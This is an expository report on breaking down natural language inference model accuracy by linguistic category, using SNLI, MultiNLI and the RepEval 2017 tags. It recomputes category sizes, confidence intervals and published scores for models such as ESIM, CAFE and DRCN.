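# Diagnosing natural language inference models by linguistic category

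## What natural language inference is and how scores are split by category

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise, which it takes as true, and a hypothesis, and gives the pair one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* means that the premise rules the hypothesis out, and *neutral* means that neither holds. Older work calls the task recognising textual entailment and often uses only two labels, entailment and its absence. Researchers adopted NLI as a test of language understanding because a program can mark the answers, while choosing the right label may require grammar, word meaning, arithmetic or knowledge of the world.

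Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators a photo caption as a model premise, "Two dogs are running through a field", with one hypothesis for each label:

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The dogs may be puppies chasing a stick, or they may not. |
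| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

The inference can use ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that dogs are animals, even though it isn't in the caption. The order of the two sentences also matters, because "there are animals outdoors" does not entail "two dogs are running through a field."

The contradiction label also depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same situation. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but the pair is neutral if there may have been two. But if any two sentences were assumed to describe the same event, a report of a Supreme Court appointment would contradict a remark about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues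 removed most of this uncertainty by tying both sentences to one photograph.

### SNLI and MultiNLI

Much of the research on category scores draws on two corpora. The older is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues built from photo captions. Its 570,152 pairs are split into 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development (tuning and analysis) and 10,000 for the final test. About 2,500 crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a caption without its photograph and wrote one sentence for each of the three labels. This kept the labels equally common but left clues to the label in the wording of the hypotheses.

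About a tenth of the pairs, including all those for development and testing, got labels from four more workers. The label that at least three of the five people chose counts as correct and is called the gold label. No label got three votes for 2% of these pairs, and researchers leave them out of the scoring. All five agreed on only 58% of the pairs.

SNLI is built from photo captions, which are short and literal, and this limits what it can be used to diagnose. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) found modal verbs such as "should" in fewer than 1% of SNLI's development pairs, compared with 28% in their own corpus, MultiNLI. Verbs of belief such as "know" appear in under 1% of pairs in SNLI and 19% in MultiNLI, and negation appears in 5% and 31%.

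MultiNLI has 392,702 training pairs, 20,000 development pairs and 20,000 test pairs. Crowd workers again wrote three hypotheses per premise, but the premises come from ten genres of American English, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone calls. Only five genres appear in the training data. Development and test pairs from those five form the *matched* section, and pairs from the other five form the *mismatched* section, which tests models on genres absent from their training. MultiNLI proved harder than SNLI. ESIM, a neural network close to the best on SNLI at the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI and about 72% on each section of MultiNLI.

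Large language models have since narrowed the room for improvement. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that the best models scored 80 to 90% on some NLI test sets. It also examined 40 MultiNLI pairs on which the label given by Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its series, had been marked wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, a majority of 100 new annotators chose the model's label over the corpus's gold label. A strong model's low score in a category may therefore partly reflect disputed labels. SNLI and MultiNLI are still in use. *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) reports results on SNLI and both sections of MultiNLI, and *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) evaluates models on two negation test sets derived from SNLI.

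### From one score to many

Two models with 72% accuracy can fail on quite different pairs. To see where each model fails, a researcher first chooses a list of categories, such as negation, quantity or time. Diagnostic sets, which began with the FraCaS problems of 1996, contain pairs chosen or written to display particular linguistic phenomena. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) surveyed these sets and found no agreement on the categories or their names. For example, quantification falls under logic in the English GLUE set but is a main category in its Arabic counterpart, ALUE. Scores for "quantifiers" from two datasets may therefore measure different abilities.

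A category tag marks a pair as containing or requiring a given phenomenon, and a pair may have several tags or none. The model then labels all the pairs without access to the tags. Category accuracy is the share of pairs with a given tag that the model labels correctly. The researcher compares it with the model's overall accuracy and with other models' accuracy on the same tag.

Williams and colleagues applied these steps to MultiNLI's development pairs. ESIM's overall accuracy was about 72%, but it scored 69% on pairs with comparatives or superlatives, 70% on pairs with discourse markers such as "however", and 75% on pairs with negation. Two simpler models also lost three to four points on comparatives, so the difficulty was not unique to ESIM. The negation score may be inflated, because contradictions make up 48% of the negation pairs, against roughly a third of the corpus, and a model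 that tends to predict "contradiction" whenever "not" appears will score higher on these pairs. Williams and colleagues thought their models might be doing this.

Comparing models within a category is safer than comparing categories within a model, because the models are tested on identical sentence pairs, while categories may differ in sentence length, word rarity and mix of labels. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) give this advice in *GLUE* for their hand-picked diagnostic set.

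### Where the tags come from

Keyword rules are the easiest way to label pairs by category. Williams and colleagues tagged a pair as conditional if it contained the word "if", and used the output of an automatic parser to find comparatives. Such rules label a whole corpus in minutes and give the same result each time. However, they find words without identifying the role those words play in the inference.

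Human judgement can go further, but it is slow. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), by Williams, Thrush and Kiela, one expert spent several hundred hours tagging 3,200 pairs by hand. People also apply the same description differently. In *Errudite* (2019), Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues asked specialists in question answering to reproduce one error category from a published analysis. Although the specialists all had the same definition, the groups they produced ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all the errors.

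A third option is to choose the tag first and then write a pair to fit it. Wang and colleagues took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers that they could easily turn into examples of a target phenomenon, and made small edits to produce each pair. The two sentences share most of their words, which leaves fewer superficial clues to the label. However, the mix of pairs reflects the researchers' choices, and a score on it does not predict performance on ordinary text.

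### Contained and required phenomena

Some tags record what is in the sentences, and others record what a reader has to work out. In *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) used both kinds among the 13 tags they gave to a sample of MultiNLI sentence pairs. Their modal tag applies if either sentence contains a word from a list of modals, such as "can", "may" or "must". Their quantity and time tag applies if understanding the pair requires reasoning about quantities or times.

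A high score on the modal tag is much weaker evidence of a skill than a high score on the time tag would be, as the examples given for the two tags show. In the modal example, the premise is that more government saving adds to the resources available for investment and "may" push down interest rates. The hypothesis repeats only the point about resources, so a model can label the pair correctly while ignoring the modal verb. In the time example, the premise is that the vice chairman joined a conference shortly before 10:00 and the secretary joined shortly before 10:30, and the hypothesis is that the secretary arrived first. Unless it guesses luckily, a model has to compare the two times to label this pair correctly.

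Williams, Thrush and Kiela tagged a phenomenon only where it contributes to the gold label. They needed an expert to do this because a list of keywords can't determine what an inference depends on. *LiTEx* (2025) instead classifies the explanations that people give for their labels. Its annotators use guiding questions, such as whether an explanation relies on recognizing that two expressions refer to the same thing, and distinguish reasoning based on the text from reasoning that uses outside knowledge. Two people may choose the same label for different reasons, so the reasoning a pair requires can depend on the reader.

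### A worked example with overlapping tags

The ten invented pairs below have tags for negation (N), quantifiers (Q) and time reasoning (T). N and Q mark words in the sentences, while T marks pairs whose inference requires reasoning about time. An imaginary model labels eight of the ten pairs correctly.

| Pair | Premise | Hypothesis | Tags | Gold label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
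| 1 | The shop is closed. | The shop is not open. | N | Entailment | Entailment |
| 2 | Ana did not call. | Ana called. | N | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| 3 | No seats were free. | Some seats were free. | N, Q | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| 4 | No guests left before noon. | Some guests left at ten in the morning. | N, Q, T | Contradiction | **Neutral** |
| 5 | Many students passed. | Some students passed. | Q | Entailment | Entailment |
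| 6 | Some children are playing. | Some children are playing football. | Q | Neutral | Neutral |
| 7 | Most shops were full. | Few shops were full. | Q | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| 8 | The bus left at nine and the train at ten. | The train left first. | T | Contradiction | **Entailment** |
| 9 | A girl is singing. | A person is singing. | none | Entailment | Entailment |
| 10 | The dog is wet. | The dog has been swimming. | none | Neutral | Neutral |

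Overall accuracy is 80%. The model gets three of the four negation pairs right (75%), four of the five quantifier pairs (80%) and neither of the two time pairs (0%). The category mean, the plain average of these three figures, is 52%. It gives the two time pairs as much weight as the five quantifier pairs. GLUE's public ranking also weights whole tasks equally, so a test set of 146 examples counts as much as one of 391,000.

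Weighting each category by its size does not bring back the overall figure either. The three categories have eleven places between them, and correct answers fill seven, which gives 64%. In general, if pair *i* has *t*ᵢ tags, and *r*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

weighted average = Σ *t*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *t*ᵢ, while overall accuracy = Σ *r*ᵢ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of pairs. Pair 4 enters the weighted average three times, and pairs 9 and 10 do not enter it at all. The two formulas are certain to agree only when every pair has the same number of tags.

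Pair 4 lowers the scores in all three categories. If the model had labelled it correctly, negation and quantifiers would both be at 100% and time at 50%. Overall accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%, but the category mean would rise from 52% to 83%. Someone who saw only the category scores might report progress on three separate abilities, even though only one answer had changed.

### Where errors occur and why

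The tags on pair 4 do not show why the model failed. The cause could be the negation, the quantifiers, the comparison of times, or something nobody tagged, such as the length of the hypothesis. Pair 8 makes time the most likely cause, but two pairs are weak evidence.

In a study by Wu and colleagues, four of ten specialists suspected that BiDAF, a question-answering model, often picks the wrong name or number because another of the same type appears nearby. Of the model's errors, 192 (5.7%) fit this description. But BiDAF answered 79% of questions correctly when such a distractor was present, against 68% overall, so it was not especially weak on these questions. Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly chosen words in the 192 passages with a meaningless symbol. The model switched to the right answer in 48% of cases. In 29% it chose a different wrong answer, usually another distractor,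 and in the remaining 23% it chose the same spot again, including the symbol. Distractors therefore caused many of these errors, but others that fit the same description had a different cause.

Even when a test isolates one feature, a low score can have more than one cause. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) studied stress tests, test sets built by a rule to isolate one phenomenon or distraction. One rule adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged but lowers a model's accuracy. After training on just 100 pairs altered this way, the model ESIM recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy and still did well on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so the low score most likely came from a gap in the training data. Similar extra training hardly helped with misspelled words, even for a version of ESIM that also processes words letter by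 letter, which suggests a weakness in the model itself.

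## The 1,000 tagged pairs of MultiNLI

Between 2017 and 2019, papers on several new NLI models reported the models' accuracy for each of the same 13 categories, using the same 1,000 sentence pairs. The pairs come from the RepEval 2017 shared task, a competition at a workshop on representing language as vectors (lists of numbers). The organisers, Nangia and colleagues, took the pairs from MultiNLI's development data, tagged them, and released the tags while the competitors were still building their systems.

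The competition rules required a system to turn each sentence into a single vector of fixed length and barred it from matching words in the premise with words in the hypothesis while doing so. ESIM does this matching, so it would have been ineligible. Five teams took part, all with systems built on BiLSTMs, neural networks that read a sentence in both directions. The best single system scored 74.5% on the matched test set, compared with 67.0% for the plain BiLSTM baseline.

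### What the tags mark

Nangia and colleagues assigned the tags by hand, except where a search for keywords was enough.

| Tag | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Conditional | Either sentence contains a conditional, such as an "if" clause. |
| Negation | Either sentence contains a negation. |
| Quantifier | Either sentence contains one of 15 words, among them "some", "most", "few", "less", "no" and "none". |
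| Modal | Either sentence contains "can", "could", "may", "might", "must", "will", "would" or "should". |
| Belief | Either sentence contains one of 15 verbs, among them "know", "think", "doubt" and "promise". |
| Antonym | The two sentences contain a pair of opposites. |
| Paraphrase | The two sentences are close paraphrases. |
| Active/passive | The hypothesis turns an active construction in the premise into a passive one, or the reverse. |
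| Tense difference | The two sentences use different tenses on any verb. |
| Coreference | The hypothesis contains a pronoun or other referring expression that only the premise can explain. |
| Quantity/time reasoning | Understanding the pair requires reasoning about quantities or times. |
| Word overlap | The two sentences share more than 70% of their words. |
| Long sentence | The premise has more than 30 words or the hypothesis more than 16. |

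The coreference example has the premise "You and I, gentle reader, are accredited members of the guild" and the hypothesis "We are recognised as members of the guild". A model has to resolve what "we" refers to. In the antonym example, the premise describes an airliner's crew as "unaware" of another hijacking, and the hypothesis describes the crew as "fully aware" of it. The word-overlap example pairs "Let's look for paua shells!" with "Let's look for sticks." Most of the words are the same, so a model that treats overlap as a sign of entailment will tend to mislabel the pair.

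A model can sometimes label an active/passive pair correctly without relating the two constructions, just as it can label a modal pair correctly while ignoring the modal verb. In the organisers' example, the premise is a passive sentence about three men flagged by Capps, an airline screening system, and the hypothesis is "Capps never flagged anyone", where "never" is a strong clue to the contradiction. The quantifier and negation tags overlap because "no" and "none" are on the quantifier list.

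The keyword tags may not follow their definitions exactly. A Stanford course notebook by Potts (2020) loads the released tags and prints one pair that has no tags, with the premise "Recently, however, I have settled down and become decidedly less experimental." The word "less" is on the quantifier list, so by the published definition this pair should have a quantifier tag. This single example doesn't show how common such omissions are.

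### What the organisers found

Nangia and colleagues could score only the systems whose teams submitted an answer for every development pair, which was optional. Three teams did so, but the team with the best single model did not. The table gives percentages for the matched pairs, then the mismatched pairs. "Alpha" and "Rivercorners" are team names.

| Tag | Share of pairs | BiLSTM baseline | Rivercorners | Alpha |
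|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 5 / 5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 80 | 100 / 100 |
| Word overlap | 6 / 7 | 50 / 58 | 63 / 62 | 63 / 76 |
| Negation | 26 / 21 | 71 / 69 | 75 / 73 | 75 / 72 |
| Antonym | 3 / 4 | 67 / 58 | 50 / 58 | 50 / 58 |
| Long sentence | 20 / 20 | 50 / 55 | 75 / 67 | 67 / 67 |
| Tense difference | 10 / 4 | 64 / 71 | 68 / 71 | 86 / 89 |
| Active/passive | 3 / 2 | 75 / 82 | 75 / 82 | 88 / 91 |
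| Paraphrase | 5 / 7 | 78 / 81 | 83 / 89 | 78 / 89 |
| Quantity/time | 3 / 8 | 50 / 46 | 50 / 54 | 33 / 46 |
| Coreference | 6 / 6 | 83 / 80 | 83 / 70 | 83 / 80 |
| Quantifier | 25 / 28 | 64 / 70 | 59 / 68 | 74 / 77 |
| Modal | 29 / 25 | 66 / 67 | 65 / 67 | 75 / 76 |
| Belief | 13 / 12 | 74 / 73 | 71 / 71 | 73 / 74 |

Quantity and time reasoning was the weakest category overall, with scores from 33% to 54%. Nangia and colleagues thought that simple sentence encoders were ill-suited to learning quantitative reasoning from this data. They also noted that the three submitted systems did relatively well on long sentences and negation. All three use attention within each sentence, which lets the network give some words more weight than others. The organisers suggested that this helps to recover the structure of long sentences and identify which words a negation applies to.

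Their main conclusion was that no tag common enough to interpret marked pairs that were dramatically harder or easier for the submitted systems than the corpus as a whole. They took this as a sign that the systems were not exploiting any narrow feature of the data. The conclusion is fair for the large categories, although the baseline's 50% accuracy on long sentences is well below its overall accuracy. The inference about narrow features is weaker, because a model that relied on a clue found in every category, such as word choice in the hypothesis, would also have fairly even scores.

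In the published table, the column for a third team, TALP-UPC, is identical to the Rivercorners column in all 26 rows. One is probably a copy of the other, since the two systems scored 67.9% and 72.1% on the matched test set and are very unlikely to have tied in every category. The scores on the large categories, such as 59% on matched quantifiers and 65% on matched modals, look more like the weaker system's, but this is a guess. Either way, the evidence on attention comes from at most two distinct sets of scores.

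### Comparison with the keyword and parser tags

Williams and colleagues also used keywords and a parser to tag the whole MultiNLI development set, with similar results. ESIM's accuracy on the pairs with each tag stayed within a few points of its overall accuracy.

The automatic tags cover far more pairs. Negation appears in about 6,200 of the 20,000 development pairs, so the sampling error in ESIM's score on negation is only about one percentage point either way. Williams, Nangia and Bowman also provide the tagging script on the corpus's home page, *The Multi-Genre NLI Corpus*, so other researchers can repeat the tagging. However, keyword rules cannot identify reasoning about quantities and times, where the RepEval systems did worst.

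Tags with similar names do not always cover the same pairs. Verbs of belief appear in 19% of pairs under the automatic tags and in 12 to 13% of the RepEval sample. For negation, the figures are 31% and 21 to 26%. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of 1,000, so the two sets of tagging rules probably differ.

### Later models on the same tags

Later models were not bound by the competition's restriction and compared the two sentences word by word. *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space* (Gong, Luo and Zhang, 2017) presents DIIN, which builds a grid with a cell for each pair of premise and hypothesis words, then searches it for patterns with a network of the type used on images. *Compare, Compress and Propagate* (Tay, Luu and Hui, 2018) presents CAFE, which matches words across the sentences, compresses each comparison into a few numbers and attaches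 these to the words before processing the sentences again. *Multi-Perspective Inferrer* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) starts from a similar baseline and adds a step that gathers evidence for entailment, neutral and contradiction separately before the model predicts a label.

All of these models scored between 77% and 79% on the matched test set. The table below lists their scores by tag, with matched pairs first. IMPI is the better of the two main versions of the Multi-Perspective Inferrer, and the ESIM column gives the scores that Tay and colleagues used for comparison.

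| Tag | ESIM | DIIN | CAFE | Cheng baseline | IMPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 100 / 60 | 57 / 69 | 70 / 85 | 69.6 / 76.9 | 56.5 / 76.9 |
| Word overlap | 50 / 62 | 79 / 92 | 82 / 87 | 92.9 / 81.1 | 89.3 / 86.5 |
| Negation | 76 / 71 | 78 / 77 | 76 / 80 | 82.2 / 76.0 | 79.8 / 75.0 |
| Antonym | 67 / 58 | 82 / 80 | 82 / 80 | 76.5 / 80.0 | 76.5 / 85.0 |
| Long sentence | 75 / 69 | 81 / 73 | 79 / 77 | 78.8 / 73.4 | 78.8 / 78.0 |
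| Tense difference | 73 / 79 | 84 / 78 | 82 / 89 | 82.4 / 77.8 | 84.3 / 72.2 |
| Active/passive | 88 / 91 | 93 / 70 | 100 / 90 | 100.0 / 90.0 | 100.0 / 90.0 |
| Paraphrase | 89 / 84 | 88 / 100 | 88 / 95 | 96.0 / 86.5 | 92.0 / 89.2 |
| Quantity/time | 33 / 54 | 53 / 69 | 53 / 62 | 66.7 / 64.1 | 60.0 / 64.1 |
| Coreference | 83 / 75 | 77 / 79 | 80 / 83 | 73.3 / 89.7 | 73.3 / 82.8 |
| Quantifier | 69 / 72 | 74 / 78 | 75 / 80 | 80.8 / 77.9 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
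| Modal | 78 / 76 | 84 / 75 | 81 / 81 | 80.6 / 81.7 | 80.6 / 77.0 |
| Belief | 65 / 67 | 77 / 81 | 77 / 83 | 77.3 / 87.9 | 78.8 / 86.5 |

Gong and colleagues compared DIIN with the RepEval systems and reported large, consistent gains on word overlap, antonyms, long sentences, paraphrases and belief verbs. They suggested that DIIN handles long sentences well partly because its pattern detector can process the whole grid at once.

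They also tested an explanation for the paraphrase score. DIIN receives a marker on every word whose stem or dictionary form also appears in the other sentence, and they expected this marker to help with paraphrases. When they removed it, accuracy on paraphrases did not fall, but accuracy on antonyms fell by about 10%. This experiment is more informative than the table alone because it changes one part of the model and shows which category is affected. But there are so few antonym pairs that the result needs checking on a larger set.

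Tay and colleagues emphasised that CAFE beat ESIM in 12 of 13 categories on the mismatched pairs and trailed by one point in the other, active/passive. On the matched pairs, CAFE was slightly behind on coreference and paraphrase and far behind on conditionals, at 70% against 100%. They noted that conditionals make up only 5% of the sample. They credited CAFE's high scores on paraphrase and active/passive to the way it matches words across sentences, though ESIM also matches words across sentences. They did not discuss quantity and time reasoning, the category where CAFE scored lowest on both the matched and mismatched pairs.

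Cheng and colleagues pointed out that both versions of their model beat the baseline on overall accuracy, but the results by category are mixed. On the matched pairs, IMPI beats the baseline in two categories, ties in five and loses in six. On the mismatched pairs, it beats the baseline in four, ties in three and loses in six. A model can improve on 20,000 pairs and still lose on most tags in a sample of 1,000, because the sample is small and the tags don't cover every pair.

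Cheng and colleagues focused mainly on word overlap, which they measured on the full development set using their own method. They sorted the matched pairs into six groups by the share of words in common. Errors were concentrated in the groups with little overlap, where the baseline's error rate reached about 40% for entailment and 30% for neutral pairs. The RepEval tag can't reveal this weakness because it marks only pairs with more than 70% overlap. Their groups are also much larger, with 2,285 matched pairs below 20% overlap.

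### How many pairs are behind each score

None of these papers gives the number of pairs for every tag. The counts and checks below were calculated for this report from the published scores.

The number of pairs in a category limits the percentages a model can score on it, so the scores Cheng and colleagues report to one decimal place are usually enough to recover that number. Their three models scored 69.6%, 73.9% and 56.5% on matched conditionals, which correspond to 16, 17 and 13 correct answers out of 23. No other size near 5% of the sample fits all three scores. On matched quantity and time reasoning, 66.7% and 60.0% correspond to 10 and 9 correct answers out of 15. The same method gives a size for every category.

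| Tag | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 23 | 26 |
| Word overlap | 28 | 37 |
| Negation | 129 | 104 |
| Antonym | 17 | 20 |
| Long sentence | 99 | 109 |
| Tense difference | 51 | 18 |
| Active/passive | 15 | 10 |
| Paraphrase | 25 | 37 |
| Quantity/time | 15 | 39 |
| Coreference | 30 | 29 |
| Quantifier | 125 | 140 |
| Modal | 144 | 126 |
| Belief | 66 | 58 |

A Stanford course handout lists seven of these counts, and all agree with the arithmetic: 15 matched and 10 mismatched pairs for active/passive, 17 and 20 for antonyms, 66 and 58 for belief verbs, and 23 matched pairs for conditionals. Cheng and colleagues also report that the word-overlap category has 37 pairs, which is the mismatched count. Only one of their 78 scores does not fit these counts, IMPI's 86.5% on mismatched belief verbs. The nearest possible score with 58 pairs is 86.2%, so this is probably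 a misprint.

The counts add up to 1,520 tags, or about one and a half per pair. Some of the differences in accuracy mean little because they come from only a few pairs. On matched conditionals, IMPI is 13 points behind its baseline, a difference of three correct answers. The 10% fall in DIIN's antonym accuracy amounts to about two pairs in either half. One answer moves a model's score by 6.7 points on matched quantity and time reasoning, and by 0.7 points on matched modals.

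### The uncertainty in CAFE's 53%

CAFE's 53% on matched quantity and time reasoning is 8 correct answers out of 15. On another 15 pairs of the same kind, it might well get 6 or 11 right. A confidence interval expresses this sampling error as a range of plausible values for the model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pairs.

The Wilson interval suits small samples. To build it, take each possible true accuracy *p* in turn and ask whether the observed share would be a surprising result if *p* were correct. If *p* is the true accuracy, the observed share in samples of *n* pairs varies with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 95% interval keeps every *p* that lies within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the observed share. Solving for the two end points gives

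[ *s* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

where *s* is the observed share and *z* is 1.96. For CAFE, *s* is 0.533 and *n* is 15, so the formula becomes (0.533 + 0.128 ± 0.283) / 1.256. The interval runs from 30% to 75%.

So CAFE might get fewer than a third of such pairs right, or nearly as many as it gets right on MultiNLI as a whole. For comparison, the Cheng baseline's 116 correct answers out of 144 modal pairs give an interval from 73% to 86%. The more familiar formula, *s* ± *z* √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), works very poorly for scores near 0% or 100%. For CAFE's perfect score on 15 active/passive pairs, it would give an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval goes down to 80%.

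The two halves of the sample together contain 54 quantity and time pairs, enough for a firmer conclusion. The last column shows each model's accuracy on the full development sets, matched and then mismatched. SMPI is the other main version of the Multi-Perspective Inferrer.

| Model | Correct out of 54 | Accuracy | 95% interval | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIIN | 35 | 65% | 51 to 76% | 79.2 / 79.1 |
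| CAFE | 32 | 59% | 46 to 71% | 79.0 / 78.9 |
| Cheng baseline | 35 | 65% | 51 to 76% | 77.8 / 77.8 |
| SMPI | 36 | 67% | 53 to 78% | 78.7 / 78.6 |
| IMPI | 34 | 63% | 50 to 75% | 79.1 / 78.9 |

Each model's interval lies entirely below its overall accuracy, though SMPI's does so only narrowly. This supports the RepEval finding that quantity and time reasoning was a real weakness, and suggests that it persisted in models that compare sentences word by word. But the five results aren't independent, because all five models answered the same 54 pairs. If a few of those pairs have doubtful gold labels, every model's score will be lower. This category also stood out among 13, and the lowest of 13 noisy scores will usually underestimate the true accuracy.

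### RepEval scores that do not fit the counts

The RepEval table reports a score of 50% for the BiLSTM baseline on matched quantity and time reasoning, which is impossible with 15 pairs. The nearest possible scores are 47% (7 correct) and 53% (8 correct).

Many other entries have the same problem. The table below lists the scores from the RepEval table or the ESIM column that no whole number of correct answers can produce, given the counts above.

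| Tag | Impossible matched scores | Impossible mismatched scores |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | none | 60, 80 |
| Word overlap | 63 | 58 |
| Antonym | 50, 67 | 58 |
| Long sentence | 50 | none |
| Tense difference | 64, 68 | 71, 79 |
| Active/passive | 75, 88 | 82, 91 |
| Paraphrase | 78, 83, 89 | none |
| Quantity/time | 50 | none |
| Coreference | none | 70, 75, 80 |
| Belief | none | 73 |

Twelve of the baseline's 26 scores are impossible, as are 11 for Rivercorners, 7 for Alpha and 8 for ESIM. All of DIIN's scores are possible, and so are all of CAFE's except 87% on mismatched word overlap, which could come from rounding 86.49 to 86.5 and then to 87. This check can only expose errors in categories with fewer than 100 pairs, because every whole percentage is possible in those with 100 or more. The scores for negation, quantifiers and modals might therefore have errors that the check can't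 detect.

The RepEval and ESIM accuracies most likely come from a different version of the tags or a different set of pairs. The organisers' leaving out some of the pairs can't alone explain the accuracies, because some of them require more pairs than the released tags contain. The scores of 82% and 91% on mismatched active/passive require at least 11 pairs, but the released tags have 10. The scores of 71% and 89% on mismatched tense difference require at least 28, but the released tags have 18. However, the RepEval table also gives each tag's share of the sample, and these shares agree with the released counts. If the sample splits into two halves of 500, 25 of the 26 shares match, all except mismatched long sentences, which is at 20% instead of 22%. The shares and accuracies in the table therefore seem to have different origins.

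Some of the most striking scores may come from very small groups of pairs. The matched quantity and time scores of 33% and 50% are possible with 6 or 12 pairs, but not with 15. With 6 pairs, the gap between Alpha and the other systems would be one answer.

The perfect scores on conditionals are suspicious for a related reason. The baseline scores 100% on matched conditionals, while the later and much stronger models score between 57% and 74%. A model that is right 67% of the time would answer 23 out of 23 correctly about once in 10,000 attempts. That conditionals are easier than average is an unlikely explanation, because the later models should then do well on them too. The mismatched scores of 60%, 80% and 100% would fit a group of only five pairs.

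This undermines the comparison that Tay and colleagues made between CAFE and ESIM. CAFE's apparent weakness on conditionals, 70% against ESIM's 100%, is probably an artifact of the ESIM column, since CAFE's 16 out of 23 equals the Cheng baseline's score and is better than DIIN's. CAFE's 20-point gain on matched quantity and time reasoning is also uncertain. ESIM's 33% there could be 5 out of 15, but other entries in the ESIM column cannot match the released tags. A later comparison for the DRCN model uses the same ESIM column.

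Scoring ESIM again on the released tags would resolve the question. Until then, DIIN, CAFE and the models of Cheng and colleagues are safer to compare because their scores fit the same counts. On the 15 matched pairs tagged for quantity and time reasoning, DIIN and CAFE each got 8 right, IMPI 9, and the Cheng baseline 10.

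## Mean and spread across categories in the DRCN comparison

In *Semantic Sentence Matching with Densely-connected Recurrent and Co-attentive Information*, Kim, Kang and Kwak (2018) scored their model, DRCN, on the 13 MultiNLI categories and compared it with ESIM, DIIN and CAFE. They also reported the mean and standard deviation of each model's category scores.

DRCN reads the sentences with five stacked BiLSTM layers and compares the words of the two sentences at every layer. Each layer receives the outputs of all the layers below it, placed side by side. Many deep networks add such outputs together instead, which Kim and colleagues thought could lose information. DRCN scored 79.1% on the full matched test set, slightly ahead of DIIN (78.8%) and CAFE (78.7%). The two new rows show larger gaps:

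| Model | Matched mean | Matched deviation | Mismatched mean | Mismatched deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 72.8 | 16.6 | 70.6 | 10.2 |
| DIIN | 77.46 | 10.75 | 78.53 | 8.55 |
| CAFE | 78.9 | 10.2 | 82.5 | 7.6 |
| DRCN | 80.6 | 6.7 | 85.7 | 5.5 |

DRCN has the highest mean and the lowest deviation in both halves. Kim and colleagues concluded that its performance was both competitive and consistent.

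### What the deviation measures

DRCN's 13 scores are enough to reproduce both figures. The table also converts the matched percentages into counts of correct answers, using the category sizes inferred earlier.

| Tag | Matched score | Correct answers | Squared distance from the mean | Mismatched score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 65 | 15 of 23 | 243.8 | 89 |
| Word overlap | 89 | 25 of 28 | 70.3 | 89 |
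| Negation | 80 | 103 of 129 | 0.4 | 78 |
| Antonym | 82 | 14 of 17 | 1.9 | 80 |
| Long sentence | 83 | 82 of 99 | 5.7 | 84 |
| Tense difference | 82 | 42 of 51 | 1.9 | 83 |
| Active/passive | 87 | 13 of 15 | 40.8 | 100 |
| Paraphrase | 92 | 23 of 25 | 129.6 | 90 |
| Quantity/time | 73 | 11 of 15 | 58.0 | 80 |
| Coreference | 80 | 24 of 30 | 0.4 | 87 |
| Quantifier | 78 | 97 or 98 of 125 | 6.8 | 82 |
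| Modal | 81 | 116 or 117 of 144 | 0.1 | 87 |
| Belief | 76 | 50 of 66 | 21.3 | 85 |

The 13 matched scores add up to 1,048, which gives a mean of 80.6. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 581. Dividing by 13 and taking the square root gives 6.7, the published standard deviation. Dividing by 12, which statisticians do when they treat the values as a sample from a larger population, would give 7.0. All eight published deviations match division by 13.

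The calculation uses one accuracy per category, all from a single set of predictions. The deviation therefore measures spread across categories, and "consistent" can only mean that DRCN does about equally well in each. The deviation can't show whether training DRCN again would give the same scores. A model that scored 80% in every category after one training run and 70% in every category after another would have a deviation of zero both times. Kim and colleagues trained eight copies of DRCN from different random starting points to combine them into an ensemble, but they did not report category scores for each copy, which would have shown the spread across runs.

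The category mean can also rank models differently from overall accuracy. The baseline of Cheng and colleagues has a higher matched category mean (81.3) than DRCN, but DRCN is more accurate on the full matched test set (79.1% to 77.7%). IMPI, an improved version of the baseline, has a lower category mean (79.2) than the baseline but is more accurate on the full development set. Small categories explain much of this disagreement. For example, the baseline's three extra correct answers on matched conditionals add one point to its mean.

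Kim and colleagues mistakenly describe each pair as belonging to one of the 13 categories. Nangia and colleagues gave each pair "zero or more" tags, and Gong and colleagues describe the data in the same words. The same pair can therefore count toward several of the 13 scores, which matters for any statistical test on them.

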